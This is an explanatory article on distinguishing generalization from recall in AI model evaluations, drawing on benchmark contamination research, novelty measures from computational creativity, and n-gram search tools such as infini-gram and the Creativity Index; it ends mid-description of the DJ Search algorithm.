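# Telling Generalization from Recall in AI Evaluations with Novelty Measures from Creativity Research

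## How does generalization differ from recall?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can reach a correct answer by generalization or by recall. It generalizes when its success on a task does not depend on having trained on that task or a close copy of it. It recalls when its success depends on reproducing, or lightly adapting, a particular item from its training data. Both can produce the same answer, word for word, and people who test AI models often need to know which one the model used. Methods from computational creativity may help them find out. Researchers in this field build programs that write poems or compose music, then measure how much the output differs from the examples given to the program. These measures suit poems and music, but it is less clear whether they can also separate generalization from recall in a test of an AI model.

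### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. During pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, when its predictions are wrong. During post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as questions paired with good answers, or mathematics and coding problems where a correct solution earns the model a reward. The training corpus is all the data from both stages. Many developers disclose little about what their corpus contains.

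Evaluators measure what a finished model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of grading the answers. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Evaluators usually treat the items as a sample from a far larger population of similar items. For example, someone who gives a model a few hundred short programming problems wants to know how well it programs in general.

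That inference requires a fair sample, and training can make the sample unfair. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near-duplicates of them, in the training corpus. A near-duplicate differs from a test item in wording or detail but not in what matters for the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a system trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than it would on unseen data.

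An evaluator cannot tell from a score whether a model recalled its answers or generalized. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in language models, points out that a correct answer to a factual question may come from memory, reasoning, or an invention that happens to be right. In one of its examples, the training documents state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at a certain university. A model that correctly names the university where A studies may have combined the two facts, or it may have trained on a page that stated the answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single benchmark score mixes competence at the test with the ability to handle unseen tasks, so two models with similar scores may deserve quite different degrees of confidence.

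### One task, four training histories

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented item: "Write a function that takes a list of daily temperatures and returns the largest change between two neighbouring days." For the temperatures 14, 15, 19 and 18, the function should return 4. A model writes a working function. Here are four things its training corpus might have contained.

| History | Relevant training material | Longest run of words shared with the test item | What the model had to add |
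|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The same sentence, with a solution | All 19 words | Nothing |
| Reworded | "Given a share's closing prices, find the biggest jump, up or down, from one session to the next," with a solution | A single word | Recognition that the problem is the same |
| More general | "Given a list of numbers and a whole number k, return the largest difference between two entries that stand k places apart," with a solution | Three words ("a list of") | Recognition that k is 1 |
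| Unseen | Loops, subtraction and finding the largest number in a list, each in other problems | Stock phrases | The method itself |

A correct answer in the verbatim case is recall by any definition, or at least could be. The reworded case is harder to classify because the model could not have passed by copying text, but it did not need to find a method either. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found such pairs by searching the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for counterparts of benchmark problems. One benchmark problem calls for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. They found a training document with a function that does the same job but has a different description and different code. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished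 lists, while the function in the training document calls itself.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term semantic duplicate for a training item that shares the logical core of a test item despite different wording. A training item counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general version of the test problem, stated with a variable k, counts. An easier problem that covers only part of the test item does not. This criterion seems reasonable, but a sufficiently broad training problem would cover a great many test items, and a model would still have to do part of the solving by recognizing the right special case.

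In the unseen case, the task is new to the model but may already be familiar to programmers. The philosopher Margaret Boden supplied the standard terms for this difference.

The four cases lie along a scale from recall to generalization, and few researchers claim to know where recall stops. Hartmann and colleagues define memorization only roughly, as learning that involves little generalization, and say that no clear line separates the two. They place repeating a specific fact at the bottom of the scale, imitating a person's writing style somewhat higher, and writing a new creative story well above both. Even the unseen case can involve recall. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), language models can assemble a memory from passages that only partly overlap, so a model may recall a solution that no single training document contains in full.

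If the corpus is open, an evaluator can search it for similar items in two main ways. One is to compare n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The temperature item has 19 words, so it contains seven runs of 13 words, the length OpenAI used to screen GPT-3's training data. A verbatim copy matches all seven, while the share-price problem and the problem with k match none.

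The other way is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The share-price problem should lie fairly near the temperature problem, but so might many texts about the weather that contain no programming.

### Would the model succeed without the similar items?

What an evaluator would like to know is counterfactual: would the model still succeed had the similar items been absent from its training? Researchers on memorization have a precise version of this question for single items. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models trained on random subsets of the data, some with the item x and some without it:

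mem(x) = E[ M(f_S, x) | x in S ] − E[ M(f_S′, x) | x not in S′ ]

Here f_S is the model trained on the subset S, M is its performance on x, and E is the average over many subsets. A large difference means that the models had to train on x to do well on it. If performance is high whether or not x was in the training subset, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) treats the success as generalization. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives an example of the opposite extreme, a picture of a cat mislabelled "chair." A model trained on the picture can learn to answer "chair," but a model trained without it would be unlikely to.

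For benchmark items, though, removing one training example at a time can be very misleading. Suppose the corpus holds one verbatim copy of the temperature problem and a dozen rewordings, and the model passes on 90% of attempts (all pass rates here are invented). It passes on 88% when retrained without the verbatim copy, and on 40% when retrained without the rewordings as well. Applying the formula to the verbatim copy alone gives a difference of 2 percentage points, so the success looks like almost pure generalization. Removing the copy and all the rewordings gives a difference of 50 points. The remaining 40% is the model's pass rate without training on the task or a near-duplicate.

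The evaluator must judge how large a family of similar items to remove from the training data. Removing the problem with k as well may lower the success rate further. Removing every program with a loop would probably make the model fail, but only because it could no longer program, so the failure would not show that its earlier success was recall. All generalization depends on some training, so a claim that a model generalizes is incomplete until the evaluator states which items counted as too similar.

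The bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone can run the experiment. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that a given model either trained on an item or did not, so the other outcome has to be estimated. The paper estimates averages over many items. With small models, training on random subsets of the data helps, because each model can serve as the comparison for every item left out of its subset. This does not help much with frontier models, because developing a single leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates.

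Evaluators mostly rely on indirect evidence, especially how close a test problem is to the nearest training item. However, a problem can closely match a training item without the model's answer depending on that item. A model may have trained on an exact copy of a problem that it would have solved anyway, and a search of the corpus will still flag that problem.

### Why the difference matters

The clearest reason to distinguish generalization from recall is to forecast how a model will perform on unfamiliar problems. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested language models on finding the best move in three kinds of chess position, with 500 of each. Each familiar position occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers created the near-familiar positions by playing ten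 random legal moves per side and discarding any position that appeared in the database. They created the unfamiliar positions by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move 0.2% of the time in familiar positions, 8.2% in near-familiar positions and 51.6% in unfamiliar ones. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The rules for legal moves are the same on every board, so an evaluator who had tested only openings would have concluded that both models could follow them and forecast few illegal moves anywhere.

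These figures should be read with caution. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models have since appeared. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers in faulty notation, so Gemini's results are cleaner evidence, although the overall pattern also held in a second notation. Pleiss and colleagues could not inspect the training data. Because random boards differ from openings in more than familiarity, they regard the drop in move quality as partly confounded with difficulty and rely more on the illegal moves. At a moderate reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 played far better on all three kinds of board, but the ratio of its average loss per move on unfamiliar boards to that on familiar boards rose from about 16 to about 25.

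*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations which do not separate memorization from generalization may overstate what a system can safely do in deployment. The distinction matters more for dangerous abilities. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If such a model scores well on laboratory questions that were in its training corpus, the score may exaggerate how much the model could help when an experiment fails in a way that no document describes. However, the model could still be dangerous if it can recall a working protocol. Developers could remove such documents from the training data, which should remove an ability that depends on recalling them but may leave a more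 general one in place.

### Is recall good enough in practice?

Some people doubt that the difference between generalization and recall matters much to users. Developers could add all common tasks to the training data, and a model trained on tasks similar to nearly everything people ask for would be very useful even if it generalized little. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own project and call it valid. Recall also has merits. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that a model that cannot reproduce a fact faithfully tends to produce fluent but unfounded text, and that memorizing rare examples can be necessary for good performance.

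The reply concerns what the score can predict and does not dispute the usefulness. Testing on unseen items requires keeping training and test data separate. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that developers who give up this separation should say so, and that interpolating between known examples may still not match real generalization in practice. Once training has covered the common tasks, a high score on them mainly shows that the coverage worked. It is weaker evidence about tasks that are rare or that nobody thought to include. Part of a gain may also be what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, which extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

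The objection seems largely right for a company that wants routine code written, provided its routine work resembles everyone else's. But it does not help someone who has to forecast a model's performance on unusual work, and the chess results suggest how far off such a forecast can be. Spiesberger and colleagues also caution against the opposite error of dismissing benchmark gains as illusory. In their view, contamination makes the gains hard to interpret.

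## What do creativity researchers mean by novelty?

To rule out recall, an evaluator must decide what counts as a copy. Creativity researchers face much the same decision, because a program that only reprints its example poems has not written any poems of its own. Most of them start from a definition that requires a creative product to be both original and effective, or useful. Psychologists proposed versions of this definition in the 1950s, and Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave the usual modern statement in a 2012 article, "The Standard Definition of Creativity." Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that the article remains the most cited in its journal, but that the definition has proved difficult to turn into a score.

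The requirement of usefulness excludes nonsense. In *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity*, Canaan, Menzel and colleagues (2018) imagine a "poem generator" that prints long strings of random characters. Its output would differ greatly from every existing poem, but it would hardly be poetry. According to the survey *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024), some theorists would drop usefulness from the two-part definition, while others would add a condition about how the product came about. The philosopher Berys Gaut points out that movements of the earth's crust can produce valuable and sometimes original diamonds, yet few people would call the crust creative.

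The standard definition also does not specify what a product must differ from to be original. A student may find a proof that is new to them but that mathematicians have known for a century.

### New to the model or new to the record?

Margaret Boden separated these two cases. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie summarizes the distinction in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007). An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is original as far as its creator is concerned, even if someone else had it long before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if it is new to the whole culture. (Boden's full definition of creativity has more conditions. As Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) report in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, it requires ideas to be surprising and valuable as well as new.)

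For an AI model, the psychological sense becomes "new to the model," meaning absent from its training data, and the historical sense becomes "new to the record," meaning absent from everything people have recorded. Ritchie follows Boden in holding that anyone studying how an agent produces ideas should care about the psychological sense, because they want to know what the agent could add to its initial knowledge. An evaluator trying to detect recall should care about it for the same reason. Nobody has a list of everything a person has read, but such a list exists for a model, at least in principle, although the developer may keep it secret.

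### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie wanted to measure what a particular program produced instead of arguing in general about whether computers can be creative. He published a first set of criteria in *Assessing Creativity* (2001) and had expanded it to 18 by 2007. Human judges rate each output from 0 to 1 for typicality (is this a poem?) and quality (is it a good one?). They do not rate novelty, because Ritchie wanted to measure newness to the program, and judges would tend to rate newness to the culture by comparing an output with everything they knew.

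Ritchie calculates newness by comparing a program's outputs with its inspiring set, the examples that influenced how the program was built. These could be all the relevant works the designer knew, the works the program is meant to imitate, or a collection of examples the program consults as it runs. He mentions machine learning as one way examples can shape a program, so a language model's training corpus is a natural counterpart of the inspiring set.

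An inspiring set is an imperfect match for a training corpus because it contains works of the kind the program should produce, while a corpus also contains much unrelated text. An item can also be in the inspiring set without influencing the program. Alison Pease, Daniel Winterstein and Simon Colton suggested separating all the items a designer knew from those the designer knows to have influenced the program. Evaluators of language models have the same problem when they find a test item in the corpus and cannot tell whether the model needed it.

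Two of Ritchie's criteria measure copying directly. If I is the inspiring set and R is the set of results, they are:

share of the inspiring set reproduced = |I ∩ R| / |I|

share of the results that are new = 1 − |I ∩ R| / |R|

The bars stand for the number of items in a set, and I ∩ R contains the items that are in both.

Suppose a program trained on 1,000 riddles produces 100 different ones. Twenty are exact copies of training riddles. Thirty are light rewordings. For example, the training set has "What has keys but can't open a door? A piano," and the program prints "What has lots of keys but opens no doors? A piano." The other 50 are not that similar to any training riddle. The program has reproduced 20 of the 1,000 riddles, or 2% of its inspiring set, and 80% of its results (1 − 20/100) count as new.

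That figure counts the 30 rewordings as new. Ritchie calls the poor handling of similarity an important weakness of his framework. He suggests that an evaluator choose a measure of distance between items and count any result within a distance d of the inspiring set as a copy. If the rewordings fall within that distance, the share of new results drops to 1 − 50/100 = 50%.

| What counts as a copy | Copies among the 100 riddles | Share counted as new |
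|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 20 | 80% |
| Identical or lightly reworded | 50 | 50% |
| The same pun in any wording | 60 | 40% |

The last row assumes that ten of the remaining riddles reuse a known pun in a new setting, such as "Why did the locksmith give up the piano? None of the keys fitted." Whether these are near-duplicates depends on what the test is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know if the program can find puns should count them as copies, but someone interested in how it tells a joke perhaps should not. The formula doesn't define a near-duplicate, so an evaluator has to report the rule they used along with the percentage.

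Researchers who applied the criteria to real programs mostly counted exact matches, and the novelty scores were nearly always close to 100%. Ritchie reviews several cases, including the poetry generator WASP, which started from a single 16th-century Spanish sonnet and produced 168 stanzas of up to four lines. None matched the sonnet, since a stanza cannot be identical to a whole sonnet. Another program, Dupond, scored between 97.5% and 98.5% for newness, even though it only paraphrases sentences by replacing some of their words with synonyms or more general terms.

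Deolekar and Abraham (2019), in *Towards Automation of Creativity*, tested a program that composes for the tabla, a pair of Indian hand drums. The inspiring set was one theme, and the program wrote variations on it. The rules of the genre allow a variation to use only the drum strokes found in its theme. They assessed 20 variations on each of five themes. None was identical to its theme, so all 100 counted as new. Varying a theme is a legitimate musical task, and trained players rated the results fairly well, but almost any variation would have differed from its theme and so counted as new. Ritchie says that avoiding the inspiring set is not, on its own, evidence of interesting creativity. He meant assessors to choose among his criteria, some of which combine newness with quality.

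### One extra carbon atom

Chemists who design drugs with machine learning use nearly the same measure. Their usual novelty score is the share of valid generated molecules that do not appear in the training set. This score does detect plain copying. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for molecule generators, includes a deliberately trivial program that draws molecules at random from the training set. The program scored 0.998 and 0.929 out of 1 on two measures of how closely the outputs resemble the training molecules as a group, and 0.000 on novelty.

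A very simple program can score well on novelty. In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues described AddCarbon, which takes a random molecule from the training set and adds one carbon atom. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2023) tested it again in *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation*, using a standard collection of about 250,000 molecules as the reference set. All of AddCarbon's molecules were chemically valid, 99.94% were novel, meaning absent from the reference set, and 99.86% were different from one another. Ten machine-learning methods in the same comparison scored between 99.98% and 100% for novelty, so the score barely distinguishes them from AddCarbon.

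AddCarbon makes small changes to particular stored items, which is recall as defined here. A program that only recalls can therefore achieve a novelty score near 100%. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato suspect that newer generators may also be producing variants of known molecules, though less directly, and call for research into whether they are.

Some researchers had drawn stronger conclusions from such scores. *Scaffold-based molecular design using graph generative model* (2019) presents a program that builds molecules around a given core, or scaffold. Its outputs were mostly new and mostly different from one another, although 79,700 of the 85,318 scaffolds in the training set came with fewer than ten molecules each. The paper concludes that simple memorization was unlikely and that the model had learned general chemical rules. This is a good argument against verbatim copying, because a program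 that only repeated its examples would soon run out of them. It is a weaker argument against light adaptation, because a program can often make several new molecules from one example by adding an atom in different places.

Chemists now interpret novelty more carefully. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) cites AddCarbon and treats novelty mainly as a sanity check against memorization. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) reports novelty alongside two other measures: the share of molecules whose scaffold is absent from the training set, and each molecule's similarity to its nearest neighbour in that set, averaged over all outputs. Both should expose AddCarbon, since adding a carbon atom to the edge of a molecule normally leaves the scaffold unchanged and the molecule very similar to its nearest neighbour. *ReproBAIT*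 (2026), a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools, includes a warning that novelty does not demonstrate extrapolation beyond the training distribution.

Measuring distance improves on exact matching, but a large distance does not mean that a task is difficult. In an example from Canaan and colleagues, the inspiring set consists of four points, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and a program produces the point (10, 100). This point is about 91 units from the nearest example, so it scores as very new on a distance measure. But a program that has fitted the curve y = x² to the examples would predict it exactly, so it might have no novelty on a measure based on surprise.

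The surprise measure would mislead an evaluator here. The program had no point near (10, 100) to copy and succeeded by finding the rule, which is generalization. The point (1.5, 2.25) is much closer to the examples, but finding it requires the same rule. Although distance from the training data makes recall less plausible, closeness does not show that the program recalled its answer.

### What follows from a result that nobody had recorded?

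Evaluators often cannot search the training corpus, though they can search the published record. Newness to the record is useful to them because of a short argument:

1. If a model recalled a result, then the result or a near-duplicate was in its training corpus.
2. Everything in the training corpus is part of the record.
3. So if neither the result nor a near-duplicate is in the record, the model did not recall it.

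The logic is sound, but each premise needs care. The first concerns the result as a whole. A long proof may be new to the record while most of its steps are well known, and a model could have recalled all of those steps and contributed only their combination. We can't tell from the argument how large that contribution is. Near-duplicates matter because, as with AddCarbon, some molecules may well be new to chemistry even though each has a close relative in the training set.

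The second premise is true only if "the record" includes a lot of material that outsiders can't search. Developers may pay specialists to write problems and solutions that nobody publishes. A model may also have found a solution during post-training, earned a reward for it, and reproduced it later in a test. An evaluator can establish only that a competent search found nothing. That is strong evidence when the problem is famous and many experts have worked on it, but much weaker evidence when the problem is an obscure exercise.

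A result can be already known and still be new to the model, as when a program rediscovers something that was missing from its training data. Brown and colleagues built tasks on this principle in *GuacaMol*. In the similarity tasks, they removed a known molecule from the training set and asked programs to generate molecules close to it. In the related rediscovery tasks, the program had to produce the target molecule itself. A program that succeeds has found a molecule that chemists already knew but that it could not have copied. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program can submit guesses and receive a score for each, and the scores guide it towards the target.

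Ritchie makes a similar point about AM, a program from the 1970s that searched for mathematical concepts. He argues that even if AM had found nothing original, it would have been useful to learn that a computer could reach many known concepts from AM's starting point.

Rediscovery matters for ordinary benchmarks because the person who wrote a test item usually knew the answer, so a correct response is almost never historically novel. An evaluator who accepted only historical novelty as evidence of generalization would have to dismiss almost every correct answer, including those the model worked out for itself. The evaluator needs to know whether the answer was new to the model, which usually requires some information about the training corpus.

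### Is it the task, the output or the method that is new?

So far "result" has covered several things, any of which can be new without the others. Ritchie distinguishes an artifact from the method of making it. If an artist invents an original way to produce sculptures and hires technicians to carry it out, critics can judge the method as a creation separately from the sculptures. With AI models, it also helps to ask separately whether the task is new.

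| Example | Task | Output | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a solution from its training data | Old | Old | Old |
| A model multiplies two random 40-digit numbers by long multiplication | New | New | Old |
| A model solves an unfamiliar logic puzzle whose answer is "yes" | New | Old | Old or new |
| A model has trained on one solution to a problem and writes a quite different one | Old | New | Possibly new |

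"New" here means new to the model. The product of two random 40-digit numbers has almost certainly never been recorded, so the model is very unlikely to have recalled it. Computing it counts as generalization, but because children learn the method at school, a correct answer tells an evaluator little about whether the model could devise a method of its own.

The logic puzzle has the opposite problem. Its answer, "yes", appears many times in any training corpus, so the output isn't novel whether the model reasoned well or guessed. Output novelty is informative only when the output is long and specific enough that it probably wouldn't occur by chance. For short answers, evaluators have to check how new the task is instead.

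In the last row, comparing outputs would suggest generalization, but the model may have learned what it needed from the task itself, which was in the training data. The nested-list problem from Spiesberger and colleagues has this structure.

The newness of the method is the hardest kind to establish, and Ritchie deliberately leaves a program's inner workings out of his criteria. He argues that people usually judge human creativity by its products, and that anyone who builds a favoured mechanism into the definition can no longer test which mechanisms work. Boden and Colton disagree, and Colton argues that an assessment should also consider how a program produces its output. Ritchie's position is reasonable for judging poems, but Colton's seems better for detecting recall, because whether an answer was recalled depends on how it was produced.

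There is a way to study the process without opening the program. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) proposed removing part of a program's input knowledge and observing which good outputs disappear. They used this to detect what they called fine-tuning, by which they meant tailoring a program's knowledge so that it produces particular works. (In machine learning the term now means further training on a smaller dataset.) As Ritchie reports it, the degree of fine-tuning for a piece of knowledge K′ is:

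ft(K′) = lost outputs that are in the inspiring set / lost outputs that are not

Suppose a program produces 40 good poems with all its knowledge and 28 of the same poems without K′. If 9 of the 12 lost poems are in the inspiring set and 3 are new, the degree of fine-tuning is 9/3 = 3. A value above 1 means K′ contributes more to reproducing known poems than to creating new ones.

This resembles retraining a language model without certain documents, though the older measure also depends on exact matches. WASP always scores zero on it because none of its stanzas is identical to an item in the inspiring set. Pablo Gervás, who wrote WASP, objected that outputs extremely similar to the inspiring set should also count.

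## What can shared word sequences show?

Gervás wanted outputs that closely resemble an example to count as copies, which requires a way to measure resemblance. For text, researchers most often look for shared n-grams, or runs of consecutive words. Developers search the training corpus for n-grams from the test items and discard the documents that contain them, a step known as decontamination. Creativity researchers use the same method to compare a model's output with a reference corpus, the collection against which they measure newness. They report the output's n-gram novelty, the share of its n-grams that are not in the corpus.

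A match for the test item in the training data means that the model may have trained on the task, while a match for the output means that it may have copied its answer. If a model trained on the temperature problem with a solution but then wrote its own program, only the search for the test item would find a match. Only the search for the output would find one if a user asked a new question and the model replied with a paragraph from an encyclopedia.

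### Searching trillions of words

A training corpus can hold trillions of tokens, too many to scan for every phrase. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids the scan by using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "at the end of" begins are therefore next to one another in the list. A program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the section it has to search, then calculates the count from their positions in the list.

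The infini-gram indexes cover 5 trillion tokens. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the program counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. *Cascade* (2026) describes a newer system that builds suffix arrays with graphics processors. Anyone who has the corpus can therefore search it quickly, but deciding how long a shared word sequence must be to count is harder.

### Which matches should remove a document?

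According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on translated training data, the GPT-3 family made n-gram decontamination standard practice. OpenAI compared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020, then switched to comparing characters for GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-4, it removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each test item, and treated the item as contaminated if any of them appeared in a training document.

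Many developers still use 13-grams. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on machine-written textbooks for training, describes a filter that discards a book if it shares even one 13-gram with a test item. The filter removed 579 books, about 0.07% of the generated text.

Such a strict rule also removes documents that contain no copied solution. *CIDR* (2026), a collection of industrial source code, dropped 907 of 404,720 files because each shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. A single PHP idiom for splitting a list accounted for 380 of them. Programmers write that idiom whenever they need it, so most of these files were probably not copies. *CIDR* still excluded them, accepting the loss of some good files to avoid keeping a copied solution.

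Other rules try to separate accidental matches from real ones. The pipeline in *MeditronFO* (2026), for medical language models, first collects every training sample that shares an 8-gram with a test question, then aligns the two texts token by token to weed out chance overlaps. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, use shorter runs of five but give rare ones more weight, so that "what is the value of" counts for less than an unusual phrase. Their score for a training document and a test item is:

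contamination score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

They treat the item as contaminated if the score reaches 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5, and settle borderline cases with special rules and by hand. Suppose a forum post contains a test question word for word but no answer. Its question overlap is 1 and its answer overlap is 0, so it scores 0.75, just below the threshold for automatic flagging. That may be the right result, since the model would not have learned the answer from the post.

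Yang and colleagues then rescored their small model without the flagged items. Its score fell from 78.6 to 76.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rose from 45.0 to 47.3 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They concluded that contamination had little effect. However, they searched the pre-training data, about 6.2 trillion tokens, only for shared words. They compared meanings only for the much smaller set of post-training instructions.

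*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) goes further with a retraining experiment. The paper tests a rule for choosing training documents. A model trained on the chosen documents beat one trained on a random selection by 4.13 percentage points. After the researchers removed every document that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark and retrained both models, the lead was still 3.40 points. This is good evidence that verbatim copies did not cause most of the gain. But the paper's conclusion that a model whose training data has no such overlap "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on" is too strong, because the filter does not remove reworded versions of those items.

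All of these n-gram rules would miss a semantic duplicate, such as the share-price version of the temperature problem, and would usually miss a translation too. *MultiSynt/MT* therefore filtered its English documents before translating them for a controlled experiment.

### Why do short runs match and long ones rarely?

The number of possible word sequences grows very quickly with length. As a rough illustration, if about 100 words could plausibly come next at each position, there are a million plausible three-word runs (100³) and ten thousand trillion plausible eight-word runs (100⁸). A corpus of a trillion words contains at most a trillion runs of any given length, so it could include every plausible three-word run many times over, but at most one in 10,000 of the eight-word runs.

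Real language is less even than this because people reuse stock phrases, but measurements show a similar shift. Liu and colleagues compared human-written text with 360 billion tokens of other text, after filtering out documents that overlapped heavily with it. For the median token, the six tokens just before it also occurred together somewhere in the collection.

A short match is almost no evidence of recall, because phrases such as "at the end of the" appear in many unrelated texts. A shared run of 13 words is hard to explain without a common source, but that source may be a licence or a proverb that thousands of documents repeat. A model can also lightly adapt a training document without leaving any long matches. If it replaced every fifth word, no shared run would be longer than four words.

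### How much do language models copy?

People reuse short phrases too, so a model's novelty score means little without a human score to compare it with. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a comparison with a set of analyses called RAVEN. The researchers studied three small models trained on Wikipedia articles and the larger GPT-2, trained on web pages. They had each model continue 1,000 passages that its developers had held back from training, then compared its continuations with the original human text. They counted an n-gram as copied if it occurred in the training data or earlier in the same text.

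Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They studied the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a collection of 334 billion tokens. Search time with their tool, Rusty-DAWG, does not grow with the size of the corpus, but its index takes about four times as much space as a suffix array.

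They illustrate the measure with letters in place of words. The corpus is "hello" and "world", and the output is "lloyd". One of the output's five letters (y) is new, as are two of its four pairs (oy and yd), two of its three triples (loy and oyd), and both of its four-letter runs. Novelty rises from 20% to 100% as the runs get longer, and both studies found the same general pattern in real text.

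| Model | Length of run | New in human text | New in model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Wikipedia models, 2021 | 2 words | 6% | 2–3% |
| Three Wikipedia models, 2021 | 3 words | 31% | 17–22% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters, 2024 | 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters, 2024 | 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters, 2024 | 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

The studies disagree about when models are more novel than people. McCoy and colleagues found that models were less novel in short word sequences and more novel in sequences longer than about six words. Merrill and colleagues found that models were more novel in sequences of up to four tokens and less novel in longer ones. They suggest that their larger models and corpus may explain the difference.

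The human baseline may also have contributed. Merrill and colleagues first tried text held back from the Pile, as in the earlier study, but a quarter of these documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. So they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date, and the human figures in the table come from those. If the 2021 baseline had a similar problem, it would have made people's writing look less original in long runs than it is.

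Both studies found that models occasionally copy long stretches of training text. GPT-2 reproduced several training passages of more than 1,000 words. The copied text often appears in many documents. All three Wikipedia models generated the same 100-word passage, which occurs 56 times in their training data. That data includes 159 formulaic articles about a rowing competition, the Boat Race. The largest Pythia model produced 64 tokens of a software licence that appears about 45,000 times in the Pile. Such copying is recall by any definition, but it gives an evaluator little evidence of how the model would solve a problem.

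Larger models may copy more. For each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the training data. These runs averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 6.2 for the largest, and 4.7 for the later human text. Liu and colleagues saw a slight increase with size in other models, while McCoy and colleagues had found no clear effect of size.

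The decoding method, which picks each next token from the model's probabilities, often matters more. A low "temperature" makes the program favour the most likely tokens. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the share of new 10-token runs from 93% to 71% for the largest Pythia model. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one. When the program kept eight candidates, novelty stayed near zero even for runs of 100 tokens. The program produced only one document under this setting, and it included 408 consecutive tokens from the training data.

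Decoding settings such as temperature change a model's output but not what it has learned. An evaluator comparing the n-gram novelty of two models therefore has to use the same decoding method for both. High-temperature text is also not better evidence of generalization. McCoy and colleagues found that every setting that increased novelty also lowered quality, which they estimated by how well another language model could predict the text.

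### The Creativity Index

A novelty figure for runs of five words can differ greatly from one for runs of ten. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine several lengths into one score, the Creativity Index. It starts from L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that do not belong to any matching run of L or more words:

L-uniqueness = words outside every matching run of at least L words / all words in the text

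The Creativity Index is the sum of L-uniqueness for every L from 5 to 12. Lu and colleagues chose this range because most texts have an L-uniqueness close to zero at the low end and close to one at the high end. The index ranges from 0, if the corpus contains the whole text, to 8, if no run of five or more words in the text matches the corpus.

The text "Seven herons argued quietly at the end of the marmalade queue yesterday" has 12 words. Suppose its only matching run of five or more words is "at the end of the." For L = 5, that run covers five words and leaves seven, so L-uniqueness is 7/12, or about 0.58. For each L from 6 to 12, no match is long enough, so L-uniqueness is 1. The index is 7/12 + 7, or about 7.58 out of 8.

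A longer match lowers the index more because it covers more words and counts at more values of L. If the only matching run had eight words, four of the twelve words would be uncovered. L-uniqueness would be 4/12 for L = 5 through 8 and 1 for the four higher values, for an index of about 5.33.

To calculate the index, a program must find every matching run. Checking all 36 runs of five or more words in the heron sentence would be easy, but a 288-word text has 40,470 of them. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, DJ Search, avoids most of these checks. When it finds a run in the corpus, it can skip the shorter runs inside it, because they must occur there too, and when a run is missing, it can skip every longer run that contains it.

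DJ Search moves a window along the text. In the heron sentence, it proceeds as follows:

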